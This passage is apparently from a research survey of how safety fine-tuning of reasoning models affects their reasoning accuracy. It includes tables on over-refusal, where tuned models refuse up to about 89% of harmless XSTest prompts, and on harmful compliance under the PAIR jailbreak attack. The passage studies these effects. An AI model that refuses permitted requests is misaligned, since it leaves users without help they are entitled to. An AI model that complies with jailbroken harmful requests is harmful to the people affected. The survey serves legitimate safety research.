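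Familiar wording is also not enough to prevent a loss. When Lee and colleagues removed the thinking traces from the self-written refusals, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy fell to 64.1%, about the same as with SafeChain or STAR-1. They suggest that switching between thinking on harmless prompts and not thinking on harmful ones may destabilize the model's reasoning.

### Correcting the model as it writes

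ThinkSafe's examples come from the model as it was before training, so they become less like what the model would write as its weights change. On-policy training avoids this by using text the model has just produced. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) describes one such method, OPSA.

OPSA uses two copies of the model. The student, which is the copy in training, responds to a prompt. The teacher is a frozen copy that reads the same prompt and the same response, along with a hidden instruction. For harmful prompts the instruction demands a brief refusal, and for harmless ones it demands a direct and helpful answer. At every token, the training nudges the student's predictions towards the teacher's, lowering

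L = Σₜ D( p_teacher(· | c, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), p_student(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ),

where x is the prompt, y is the student's own response, c is the hidden instruction and D is an average of the KL divergences in the two directions. Where the copies already agree, D is zero and the student has nothing to learn.

On 500 harmful prompts, Qwen3-0.6B disagreed most with its teacher in the first ten tokens, and the disagreement faded after about 30. It was especially large at openings such as "Sure" and "Here", where a model begins to comply. Fu and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning applies training evenly across the whole response, so it changes many tokens that have little to do with refusing.

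The teacher has to be safer than the student for this to work, so they tested 30 candidate instructions on the frozen model before training. They scored each by its flip rate, the share of harmful prompts for which it turned an unsafe response into a safe one. For Qwen3-0.6B, the flip rate was 11% for a mild instruction and 77.5% for the strict one they chose. In small trial runs, training with the mild instruction left the model complying with 73% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, compared with 5% for the strict one. The strict instruction also made the model refuse about 24% of harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, compared with almost none for the mild one.

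For the main comparison, Fu and colleagues used full fine-tuning and the same SafeChain prompts for every method, including their own re-run of ThinkSafe. The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA, HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems.

| Model | Before | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | 39.1 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
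| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.0 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

OPSA lost 0.4 points on average, while ThinkSafe lost 3.5 and SafeChain lost 4.5. OPSA's advantage over ThinkSafe was three to four points on four of the models and under one point on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The largest gains reported in the abstract, 8.85 and 5.49 points on the smallest models, are in a combined safety score.

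OPSA's average also hides a loss in mathematics. All five models did worse on both GSM8K and MATH-500 than before safety tuning. MATH-500 scores fell by 3.7 points on average, and Qwen3-0.6B's fell from 75.7% to 64.1%. Better programming scores, especially for the two larger Qwen3 models, offset most of the loss. Fu and colleagues capped responses at 4,096 tokens, so some of the changes may reflect how many tokens a model needs to finish its answer.

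ThinkSafe did much worse in the re-run than in Lee and colleagues' own experiments. Qwen3-0.6B lost seven points with full fine-tuning, compared with only one with LoRA. Training could also run to 1,875 updates (40,000 prompts in batches of 64 for three epochs) at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which is 47 times the dose for STAR-1 by the dose index D. The safety filter and the choice of the best epoch would have reduced the dose somewhat, but the re-run still shows that a model can lose reasoning accuracy when trained heavily on text it wrote itself.

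### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs. In GRPO, the model writes several responses to a prompt and a judge scores each one. Response i then receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R),

where Rᵢ is its score and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The model never has to imitate another writer, but it does have to produce some safe responses by itself before training can reinforce them.

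DeepSeek's late round of safety training for the full R1 also rewarded correct answers to reasoning problems, so R1's strong final scores don't show how much the safety part alone weakened its reasoning.

In December 2025, Jia and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same STAR-1 prompts. In reinforcement learning, a separate reward model scored the responses, while supervised fine-tuning trained models to imitate STAR-1's traces. The reasoning column averages GPQA, MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break regulations or company policies.

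| Model and training | Reasoning | AIR-Bench refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before | 54.5 | 26% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.5 | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.9 | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 67.7 | 40% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.1 | 51% |
| Reinforcement learning | 68.5 | 58% |

Reinforcement learning gave the best results, but its lead in reasoning was small, and supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1 did not lower reasoning scores on average. Jia and colleagues trained the supervised models lightly, with only 20 updates (five epochs in batches of 256) at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. That is a quarter of the amount of training in the original STAR-1 recipe.

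They suggest that reinforcement learning protects reasoning by preserving a model's uncertainty at words like "wait" and "alternatively", where it often changes course. On AIME 2024, the average entropy of the 7B model's predictions at these points was 3.12 before training, 3.00 after reinforcement learning and 2.73 after supervised fine-tuning. They link the lower entropy after supervised fine-tuning to weaker reasoning, but that model's score on the test rose slightly, from 46.3% to 46.9%.

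Sun and colleagues go further with SAVeR², published in November 2026. After a brief warm-up on 100 STAR-1 prompts, the model trains on harmful requests and reasoning problems together. GPT-4o scores its responses to harmful requests on whether the trace assesses the risk, the whole response is free of harmful content, the trace and answer agree, and the answer offers useful safe advice. The gradient projection removes conflicts with reasoning throughout. The table gives average accuracy on their five tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge.

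| R1-Distill model | Before | PPO, safety reward only | GRPO, safety reward only | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 45.9 | 44.1 | 44.2 | 47.4 |
| Qwen-7B | 65.5 | 62.1 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| Qwen-14B | 73.4 | 72.2 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

SAVeR² roughly preserved reasoning at all three model sizes, but it also trained the models on mathematics and code, so its results can't show whether on-policy safety training alone leaves reasoning unharmed. PPO and GRPO also trained the models on their own outputs, but without the mathematics and code, and reasoning scores fell by one to four points.

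Sun and colleagues also tried leaving the reasoning problems out of SAVeR². The 7B model then scored 90.6% on MATH-500, down from 92.8% before safety tuning, and 30.1% on LiveCodeBench, down from 39.8%. The LiveCodeBench drop amounts to 16 programming problems. The full method reduced it to ten, which is still a noticeable loss.

SAVeR² was also applied to the full 671-billion-parameter R1. The share of responses with a safe final answer rose from 94.6% to 98.8% on a safety test for reasoning models, while the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

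### What these methods cost to run

Lee and colleagues timed four ways of training Qwen3-0.6B on two H100 GPUs. One was a variant of ThinkSafe that keeps the model's full predictions on harmless prompts close to those of the original model, instead of training only on the sampled words. Another was on-policy self-distillation, which works much like OPSA. The combined risk score in the table averages three harmfulness scores and the over-refusal rate, so lower is better.

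| Method | GPU-hours | Reasoning accuracy | Combined risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | none | 45.0 | 48.2 |
| ThinkSafe | 6.1 | 44.0 | 29.7 |
| ThinkSafe with matched predictions | 6.9 | 45.5 | 26.4 |
| GRPO | 42.6 | 45.7 | 37.0 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 74.4 | 45.7 | 28.9 |

The on-policy methods need a lot of computing because the model has to keep writing new responses throughout training. In this experiment the extra computing had almost no benefit, since the ThinkSafe variant matched their accuracy to within 0.2 points and was safer.

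Even ThinkSafe takes a fair amount of compute by the standards of small teams. It used about as many GPU-hours on a 0.6-billion-parameter model as Muennighoff and colleagues needed to train s1, which is about 50 times larger. Most of that compute is due to the size of SafeChain. DGR starts from about a thousand examples, so the model has far less text to write and learn from.

Methods that train on fresh responses also need more hardware as models grow. Fu and colleagues used two A100 processors for their smaller models and four for each 8B model. Sun and colleagues used eight H200s for models of up to 14 billion parameters and also needed GPT-4o to grade the responses. They used 1,024 Huawei Ascend chips for the full R1.

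### Refusals written by other models

The most direct evidence against the hypothesis comes from Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University. They varied the teacher, training R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on refusals written by four different models, and measured its average accuracy on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. The teacher wrote "unguided" traces without special safety instructions.

| Teacher | Trace format | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful score |
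|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | none | 58.4 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Unguided | 58.8 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unguided | 60.3 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Long | 58.9 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Long | 58.3 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4o | Short | 59.7 | 7.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Short | 59.0 | 14.7 |

Accuracy was about the same whichever model wrote the traces, even though this model learned to reason from R1, so R1's traces should have been the most familiar and the least harmful. GPT-4o and Claude wrote only short traces, so their results don't separate the effect of the teacher from the effect of trace length. But R1 and Gemini wrote in the same formats, and switching between them changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction.

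R1-Distill-Qwen-7B may be unusually hard to damage, since it also kept its accuracy when Zhang and colleagues trained it on empty traces. But in the three other models they tested, GPT-4o's short traces left accuracy slightly higher than R1's long ones did. Two of those three models were also distilled from R1.

The low learning rate probably helps to explain why unfamiliar text did so little harm. Zhang and colleagues apparently trained at a tenth of the rate at which Xie and colleagues found large benefits from rewriting. At a low rate, familiar wording may have little damage to prevent.

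The kind of text also matters. The Tsinghua sets contained 1,000 refusals and only 100 harmless requests, whereas more than half of SafeChain's 40,000 prompts are harmless. When Lee and colleagues swapped data between models, Qwen3-1.7B was therefore trained on thousands of another model's answers to ordinary requests. That could easily change how it reasons in general, while training on a thousand of another model's refusals might not.

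## Whether the lower scores mean lost reasoning skill

Every estimate of the safety tax is a difference between two test scores. That difference can come from chance, from the way a group runs its tests, or from the tuned model refusing or skipping its thinking on problems it could still solve. Only the part of the difference that these causes don't explain would be lost reasoning skill.

### Which differences are larger than chance

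If a model solves a fraction p of the n problems in a test, the standard error of its score, in percentage points, is roughly

SE = 100 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

On AIME, where one problem is worth 3.3 points, a model with 40% accuracy has a standard error (SE) of 8.9 points. The difference between two scores near 40% has a standard error of √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or 12.6 points. A change smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be luck.

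| Safety set, model and test | Before | After | Questions | Standard error of the change | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B, MATH-500 | 91.6 | 48.8 | 500 | 2.6 | 17 |
| DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B, GPQA | 58.6 | 35.4 | 198 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B, AIME | 40.0 | 13.3 | 30 | 10.9 | 2.4 |
| SafeChain refusals, s1.1-32B, MATH-500 | 91.6 | 87.4 | 500 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
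| Full SafeChain, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME | 16.7 | 43.3 | 30 | 11.3 | 2.4 |
| STAR-1, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME | 46.7 | 40.0 | 30 | 12.8 | 0.5 |
| STAR-1, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GPQA | 46.0 | 41.4 | 198 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| STAR-1, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 34.5 | 33.2 | 12,102 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

Luck can't explain the 43-point fall on MATH-500 that Huang and colleagues found after DirectRefusal. Their AIME result, a loss of eight problems, would be much weaker evidence by itself, because SafeChain's largest gain was also eight problems on the same test. Some of that gain is probably luck, since it is the largest of two dozen before-and-after comparisons on reasoning tests that Jiang and colleagues published. It also starts from an implausibly low score.

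STAR-1's losses are mostly within the noise. The 7B model's AIME score fell by two problems. Its average over five tests fell by three points, but the standard error of that change is also about three points, because the average gives AIME's 30 problems as much weight as MMLU-Pro's 12,102 questions. Across all five model sizes, the mean loss was 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.3. These figures are compatible with no loss or with a real loss of three points.

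MMLU-Pro is by far the largest of the five tests, so it measures changes more precisely. Four of the five models gained between 0.3 and 1.2 points, and the smallest model lost 1.3. The 32B model's gain of 1.2 points is about as many standard errors from zero as that loss, so anyone who counts the loss as real should count the gain too. But MMLU-Pro tests knowledge as well as reasoning, so steady scores don't rule out some harm to the models' ability to work through long mathematical solutions.

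The formula slightly overstates the noise in a before-and-after comparison, because both models get the same problems, some of which are always easy or always hopeless. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured the noise directly in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* by testing models repeatedly with different random seeds. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 52.3% on AIME 2024 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, where the formula gives 9.1. Two single runs of that unchanged model would quite often differ by about nine points, more than the drop after STAR-1.

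They recommend at least ten runs on a test as small as AIME, but ten runs are too few to detect a small safety tax. With a standard deviation of 6.3, a team would need about 35 runs of each model before a three-point change reached two standard errors.

Zhang and colleagues retested STAR-1's 7B model, running AIME four times per model. It scored 50.8%, compared with 49.2% for the untuned model, a gain of half a problem instead of the earlier two-problem loss.

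Other researchers have found the same instability. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports 64 runs of AIME 2024 on each of several models. The best and worst runs of one 1.5B model differed by more than 20 points, and larger models, up to 32 billion parameters, were unstable too. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation methods, warns that a three-point gain from a single run is usually noise. It adds that AIME 2024 problems are partly present in training data, and that some models can complete half of them from memory. A change in an AIME score may therefore partly reflect a change in what the model recalls.

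### Why groups disagree about the same untouched model

Chance explains only some of the disagreement over starting scores. The table gives scores for two R1-Distill models before any safety tuning.

| Source | Decoding | Llama-8B, AIME | Llama-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen-7B, AIME | Qwen-7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Greedy | 16.7 | 86.6 | 40.0 | 83.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Greedy | 33.3 | 81.0 | 46.7 | 86.2 |
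| Zhang and colleagues | Sampling | 39.2 | 63.8 | 49.2 | 93.0 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | Sampling | not tested | not tested | 52.3 | 94.1 |

In greedy decoding, the model always takes its most probable next token. In sampling, it draws each token at random, and a temperature setting controls how often it picks less likely ones. Both groups that used greedy decoding got lower scores for the Qwen model on both tests. Likewise, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that higher temperatures generally gave better peak accuracy. One likely reason is that greedy decoding can make a model repeat itself endlessly. Jiang and colleagues penalized repetition to prevent this on their coding tests, but not on mathematics.

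The Llama model's scores don't follow this pattern. Zhang and colleagues measured the highest of its three AIME scores but the lowest of its MATH-500 scores, so decoding can't be the only difference.

Greedy decoding reduces the role of chance in scores but doesn't eliminate it. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* reports steadier but not identical scores at temperature zero, and *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that scores varied between runs even when token selection was fully deterministic. Safety tuning also changes the weights slightly throughout the model, which can change the steps in a greedy solution without making the model any better or worse.

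Hardware and software also affect scores. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on five computing clusters, its AIME score varied by up to six points, even after averaging over seeds. Switching from one testing program to another lowered s1.1-7B's score from 22.2% to 17.7%.

Groups also differ in how long they let a model's response be. Xue and Mirzasoleiman allowed 32,768 tokens per response, while Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 for the thinking trace and answer together. A model that reaches the limit before giving an answer gets no credit. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that short limits lower scores, especially on problems that need long solutions.

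These problems would largely cancel out if they affected a model equally before and after tuning, but tuning can change how much a model loops, how long it thinks and how it formats an answer. A setting that handicaps the tuned model more than the untouched one can therefore produce a false loss, or a false gain if it handicaps the untouched model more.

The results that show the largest safety tax contain a clear warning of this. Xie and colleagues report a MATH-500 score of 19.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model from which s1.1-7B was built, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 77.1% for the same model. The token limit probably didn't cause the gap, because the two groups report similar scores for s1.1-7B (81.4% and 80.8%), which writes much longer solutions. More likely, Xie and colleagues' testing software failed to credit many of the chat model's correct answers.

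s1.1-7B scored 10.2% on this test after DirectRefusal and 20.0% after R1-ACT. If safety tuning made the model answer more like a chat model, the same fault could also have hidden many of its correct answers. These two scores therefore can't show how much mathematical skill the model lost.

### Refusing or skipping instead of reasoning

A tuned model can also fail a problem without trying to solve it. The clearest evidence comes from programming, where Xue and Mirzasoleiman's fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless questions. The standard test software hides these refusals by starting each answer with a stock phrase.

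The phrase has the opposite effect on an untuned reasoning model, which would normally think first. Because the response already starts with the code, the model skips its thinking trace and does worse. The software therefore raises the tuned model's score and lowers the untuned model's, which can make a real loss from tuning look like a gain.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that this happened in the SafeChain experiments, where R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's HumanEval score was suspiciously low before tuning and much higher afterward. The explanation fits the model tuned on GPT-3.5's answers, which have no thinking traces and would have taught it to answer directly. It fits SafeChain itself less well, because SafeChain teaches the model to think and produced almost the same gain.

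Refusals and skipped thinking could also account for a large loss in mathematics. Suppose a tuned model refuses or skips its thinking on a share q of the problems. If its accuracy is A₁ when it thinks and A₂ when it doesn't, its score is

(1 − q) × A₁ + q × A₂.

Before tuning, s1.1-32B solved 91.6% of MATH-500. After DirectRefusal, Huang and colleagues measured 48.8%. The model would get that lower score if it refused about 47% of the problems and solved the rest as well as before.

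The training set could plausibly teach this habit. Every thinking trace in it is the same single sentence, so training makes the model more likely to write that sentence and then end the trace. The set contains no harmless requests, so nothing in it discourages the model from doing the same on a mathematics problem. If the model does end its trace early, it has to answer without the intermediate steps it normally relies on.

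STAR-1 also contains only harmful requests, but its traces discuss the particular request, so a model can't learn to predict them without using the prompt. Brevity alone doesn't seem to cause the problem either, since Zhang and colleagues' short traces did much less damage on average than their empty ones.

Xie and colleagues found some direct evidence when they read their tuned models' responses to harmless prompts, which contained many stock phrases from the safety sets, including "I should not answer this question". They think repeating such phrases also explains why the models' answers on MATH-500 shared so few phrases with the original model's. But they didn't report how many mathematics problems the models refused, so this explanation remains a reasonable guess.

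If s1.1-32B had only stopped doing its long thinking after DirectRefusal training, it should still have scored about as well as Qwen-32B-Instruct, the chat model it came from. But it solved 82 fewer MATH-500 problems. It therefore lost some skill, unless it refused some problems or answered them without the working that chat models usually show.

The smaller loss with SafeChain's refusals is harder to explain by a habit of stopping early, because their reasoning traces run to several paragraphs. The model's thinking may still have become shorter. In the example about a Spanish swear word, Huang and colleagues omitted 731 words of the original model's trace to save space, but only 211 of the SafeChain version's. One example can't establish a pattern, and a shorter trace isn't necessarily worse. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that shorter responses were more often correct, probably in part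 because easy problems need less work.

### Abilities that come back

A model can also seem to lose an ability that further training quickly restores, which researchers call spurious forgetting. In the main experiment of *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model learned one task and then trained on a second. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the first task fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then retrained it on half of the first task's data and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, which would have been impossible if the model had forgotten the material. Retraining after the model had finished the second task still restored accuracy to 96%.

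Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how this can happen. They use a small network that turns each question into an internal state and then reads an answer from that state. All the questions have something in common, and the number α measures how much. As the network trains on new facts, the internal state h of every old fact changes at a rate of about

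dh/dt = −α δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. The old states all move in the same direction, so they remain as distinct from one another as before. But if the new answers are concentrated in one part of the vocabulary, the shift makes the network favor those answers for every question. The old facts are still stored, and the network can no longer read them out.

When the new answers were spread over the whole vocabulary, the error signals largely canceled out and this sudden collapse didn't occur. In a pretrained language model, the researchers restored the old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update.

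A thousand identical thinking traces are an extreme case of concentrated answers. The same kind of shift could make a model favor refusal on every prompt without reducing its reasoning skill. This would also help explain why training sets with varied traces do less damage. But Palit and colleagues studied the recall of single facts. A competition problem can take thousands of tokens of reasoning, and slight damage at each step could add up to a wrong answer.

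They also found a slower kind of forgetting, in which changes specific to each fact built up as training continued. Removing the common shift did little to reverse this forgetting. If reasoning behaves similarly, a short run of safety tuning might mostly hide the skill, and a long run would also weaken it.

Xie and colleagues restored most of s1.1-7B's refusals with just ten examples, which they take as a sign that reasoning training had not erased the model's knowledge of what to refuse. Reasoning skill could likewise survive safety tuning, but only a separate test could show whether it does.

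### How to tell the difference

The easiest check is to read the failed responses and sort them into refusals, answers without a thinking trace, responses that hit the token limit, and complete attempts with a wrong answer. Only a rise in the last group would point to weaker reasoning. The team should compare results on the same problems before and after tuning, since the problems that still get a thinking trace may be easier than average.

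A stronger test is to make the tuned model reason at length. Jiang and colleagues used a method called MoreThink, which extends the "Wait" technique from s1, to study safety. They kept a model from ending its reasoning trace until it had tried to end it ten times or had written 10,000 tokens. A team could do the same on mathematics problems, starting the trace with a few words of an ordinary solution so that the model doesn't open with a refusal. If accuracy returned to its old level, the model still had the skill. The untuned model would need the same treatment, because longer reasoning might raise its score too.

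Repeated sampling would also help distinguish refusals from lost skill. If a model refused at random 47% of the time, it would refuse the same problem eight times in a row only about one time in 400, so it would attempt nearly every problem it could still solve at least once. A model that had lost the skill would keep getting the wrong answer. This test would not work for a model that always refuses the same problems.

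Brief retraining is the most direct test for spurious forgetting. A team could train the safety-tuned model on about 50 worked solutions, unrelated to the test problems, and measure how much accuracy returns. Because s1.1 learned its long reasoning from only 1,000 examples, the team should also train the original chat model on the same 50 solutions as a control. If the safety-tuned model improved far more than the chat model, it must have kept much of what it had learned. The team would also have to repeat the safety tests afterwards, since training on worked solutions weakened the refusals originally.

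## How much safety the cheap recipes buy

A small loss of reasoning accuracy means little by itself, because the easiest way to avoid a safety tax is to barely change the model. Training at a learning rate of zero would preserve accuracy but leave every harmful answer in place. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on safety but be useless. A fair comparison therefore also has to measure how many harmful answers a recipe removes and how many harmless requests the model now refuses.

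### Comparing recipes at equal safety

If h is a model's harmful score, the share of harmful answers that a recipe removes is

R = 1 − h(after) / h(before).

Dividing by the starting score makes results from different tests somewhat easier to compare. Huang and colleagues tuned R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on DirectRefusal, and Wang and colleagues tuned it on STAR-1. By this measure, both datasets made the model safer by the same amount.

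| Safety set | Harmful score before | Harmful score after | Share removed | Change in GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 50.7 | 6.3 | 88% | −15.2 |
| SafeChain, harmful requests only | 50.7 | 42.1 | 17% | −1.0 |
| STAR-1 | 31.6 | 3.9 | 88% | +5.0 |

DirectRefusal and STAR-1 both reduced harmful answers by 88%, but DirectRefusal lowered the GPQA score by 15 points, while STAR-1 caused no measurable loss. SafeChain also caused almost no loss, but it removed only one in six harmful answers, so its result isn't evidence that a model can be made safe with little loss in reasoning.

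Training on the full SafeChain set also gives weak protection. The RealSafe-R1 paper tested the 8B model that Jiang and colleagues had trained on it. The StrongREJECT score for harmful compliance, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.36 to 0.19 on plain requests but only from 0.71 to 0.68 under the PAIR attack. The 8B version of RealSafe-R1 scored 0.00 on plain requests and 0.25 under PAIR.

Whether two recipes count as equally safe can depend on the test. On s1.1-7B, Xie and colleagues found that STAR-1 left reasoning accuracy 22 points higher than DirectRefusal did. On the three sets of requests they scored with Llama Guard, the two recipes removed 97% and 99% of harmful answers. On BeaverTails, which has its own judge, STAR-1 removed only 69%, while DirectRefusal removed 98%. By that test, some of STAR-1's reasoning advantage may come from leaving the model less safe.

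Safety rates from different papers are hard to compare even when the judge and the requests are nominally the same. Jiang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both ran the untouched R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on StrongREJECT with greedy decoding and Llama Guard as the judge, but one group got a safety rate of 50.5% and the other 74.1%. That gap is larger than the 17 points SafeChain added to the 7B model on this test. The cause isn't clear, since the two groups' figures for the untouched 7B model agree to within half a point.

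Jiang and colleagues also report a baseline that needs no training. When they made the original 7B model skip its thinking trace, its safety rate was 99.7% on StrongREJECT and 89.2% on WildJailbreak. Wang and colleagues measured 99.0% and 87.6% for the same model after STAR-1, with thinking on. So STAR-1 made the model about as safe with thinking as it already was without it. The benefit of the training is that the model can refuse harmful requests and still reason about everything else.

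### Refusing harmless requests

Safety tuning also makes models refuse harmless requests, which most reasoning averages don't measure. Xie and colleagues tested s1.1-7B for this over-refusal with XSTest. The model answered all of the harmless prompts before safety tuning, but only 49.8% after DirectRefusal, 49.2% after STAR-1 and 81.2% after R1-ACT. STAR-1 had preserved reasoning far better than R1-ACT, so the choice between them depends on whether a team cares more about reasoning or about answering harmless requests. The XSTest prompts are written to sound dangerous, so a model that refuses half of them would probably refuse a much smaller share of everyday requests.

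Over-refusal appears as quickly as safety does. With ten STAR-1 examples, the model's safety rate reached 98.2%, but it answered only 30.2% of the harmless prompts. Its harmful score on BeaverTails was 3.1, compared with 17.1 for the model trained on all 1,000 examples. The ten-example model refused more of both the harmful and the harmless requests, as one would expect if the two models differed mainly in how readily they refuse.

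XSTest's harmful prompts provide a check for this. The refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones roughly measures how well a model tells them apart. The gap is zero for a model that refuses everything or refuses at random. The table uses the full refusals that RealSafe-R1 reports for each R1-Distill model before and after training.

| Model and training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Gap before | Gap after |
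|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, RealSafe-R1 | 35.5 → 85.5 | 18.0 → 72.0 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| 7B, RealSafe-R1 | 35.5 → 98.0 | 8.4 → 88.8 | 27.1 | 9.2 |
| 8B, RealSafe-R1 | 24.5 → 87.0 | 6.8 → 35.6 | 17.7 | 51.4 |
| 14B, RealSafe-R1 | 24.5 → 87.0 | 4.8 → 23.6 | 19.7 | 63.4 |
| 32B, RealSafe-R1 | 26.5 → 81.0 | 4.8 → 18.8 | 21.7 | 62.2 |
| 8B, SafeChain | 24.5 → 25.0 | 6.8 → 0.4 | 17.7 | 24.6 |

The three larger RealSafe-R1 models became much better at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, while the two smaller models mostly just refused more of both. The gap between the harmful and harmless refusal rates has to narrow as both approach 100%, so the 7B model may not have become worse at recognizing harm. SafeChain almost eliminated refusals of harmless prompts but didn't add refusals of harmful ones.

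Estimates of over-refusal can also differ widely between groups. Zhang and colleagues, who compared trace formats, tested the same RealSafe-R1 7B model on 150 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts and found that it refused 36.0%, while its makers reported 88.8%. The choice of prompts can't explain the gap, because even if the model had refused all of the other 100, the total would be only 62%. The groups must have generated or graded the responses differently. Their figures for the 32B model are close, at 16.0% and 18.8%.

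### Adding harmless examples

The obvious remedy is to include harmless requests in the safety set. To make the 915 that they added to STAR-1, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the set's harmful requests, had DeepSeek-R1 answer the results, and filtered out refusals and poor answers. For the two models they retrained, they measured acceptance on XSTest as

acceptance = (C + P/2) / N,

where C is the number of full answers, P is the number of partial refusals and N is the number of prompts.

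| Training set | Acceptance of harmless prompts | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | 68.9 | 94.0 | 56.3 |
| STAR-1 with harmless examples | 78.1 | 90.3 | 57.2 |

The harmless examples reduced over-refusal and may have improved reasoning, but they weakened safety. The share of safe responses fell from 94.0% to 90.3%, so unsafe responses rose from 6.0% to 9.7%, an increase of more than half. The gain in reasoning also doesn't quite make up for the loss from safety tuning. The reasoning averages correspond to the 7B and 8B models, which together averaged 58.4% before any such tuning.

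Zhang and colleagues got a larger improvement from fewer examples. When they trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 1,000 refusals alone, it refused up to 54.7% of harmless prompts, depending on the trace format. Adding 100 harmless requests with R1's answers cut this to 6.7–12.0%. The harmful score rose from 1.3–2.0 to 4.0–7.3, and reasoning accuracy hardly changed.

This probably overstates what 100 harmless examples can do. Zhang and colleagues took them from XSTest and measured over-refusal on the remaining 150 prompts, so the test questions were very similar to ones the model had trained on. The harmless examples also had long answers, so although they were only 9% of the examples, they made up about a quarter of the text in the long-trace set and almost half in the short-trace set.

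After training on R1-ACT, s1.1-7B answered 81.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, perhaps because R1-ACT includes 100 harmless examples. When Xie and colleagues trained the model on only ten R1-ACT examples, all of them harmful, it answered 43.8%. They credit the difference to the harmless examples, but some of it may come from the larger amount of data. STAR-1 has no harmless examples, yet going from ten to 1,000 of its examples raised the answer rate by 19 points.

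In the original measurement of the safety tax, Huang and colleagues left out SafeChain's harmless requests, the part of the set most likely to prevent over-refusal. They measured reasoning accuracy and harmful answers, but not how often their models refused harmless requests. DirectRefusal could therefore have harmed their 32B models more than the reasoning scores suggest.

### Safety on harder requests

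Almost any safety dataset teaches a model to refuse plain harmful requests, which are the easiest to refuse. Zhang and colleagues compared three recipes on the same 50 harmful questions, asked plainly and then under the PAIR attack, with up to three attempts at each. The long traces are the ones R1 wrote when the team strictly instructed it to refuse at once.

| Model and training | Reasoning | Harmful score, plain | Harmful score, PAIR | Harmless prompts refused |
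|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 58.4 | 60 | 66 | 0.8 |
| 7B, STAR-1 | 58.9 | 0 | 42 | 34.0 |
| 7B, RealSafe-R1 | 58.3 | 0 | 8 | 36.0 |
| 7B, long traces | 58.9 | 4 | 12 | 6.7 |
| 32B, before | 73.5 | 36 | 64 | 2.0 |
| 32B, STAR-1 | 70.6 | 0 | 46 | 12.4 |
| 32B, RealSafe-R1 | 72.3 | 0 | 12 | 16.0 |
| 32B, long traces | 73.4 | 0 | 8 | 7.3 |

The recipes look equally safe on plain requests. Under attack, STAR-1 removed only about a third of the harmful answers, while the other two recipes removed more than 80%. Models trained with those two recipes have reasoning scores close to those of the STAR-1 models, so the extra robustness didn't make them worse at reasoning.

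RealSafe-R1 and the long traces were about equally safe under attack, with harmful scores within four points of each other. They differed mainly in over-refusal, where the long traces did much better. Zhang and colleagues were testing their own recipe, though, and its training on XSTest prompts gave it an advantage on over-refusal. Both recipes included jailbreak prompts in training, which probably helped against PAIR.

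Most safety figures are based on one response per request, but users can ask again. Jiang and colleagues gave the full DeepSeek-R1 60 StrongREJECT requests five times each. It responded safely 93.7% of the time, but only 78.3% of the requests got five safe responses. If attempts were independent, even a model that responded safely 98% of the time would give at least one unsafe response in five attempts for about 10% of requests.

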